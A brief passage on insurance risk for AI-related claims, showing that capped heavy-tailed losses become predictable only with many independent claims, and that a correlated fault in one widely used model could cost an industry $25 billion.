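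A cap does not make the yearly total predictable if incidents are rare. With a $25 million limit and α = 1.2, the insurer's ten serious claims a year cost a total of $4.3 million on average, with a standard deviation of $4.5 million. An industry with 1,000 such claims a year would pay $434 million on average, with a standard deviation of $45 million, so its total would be much more predictable.

That calculation still assumes the claims are independent. If a fault in one widely used model led to 1,000 claims, each for the full $25 million, the industry would owe $25 billion, which is more than 500 standard deviations above its average year.
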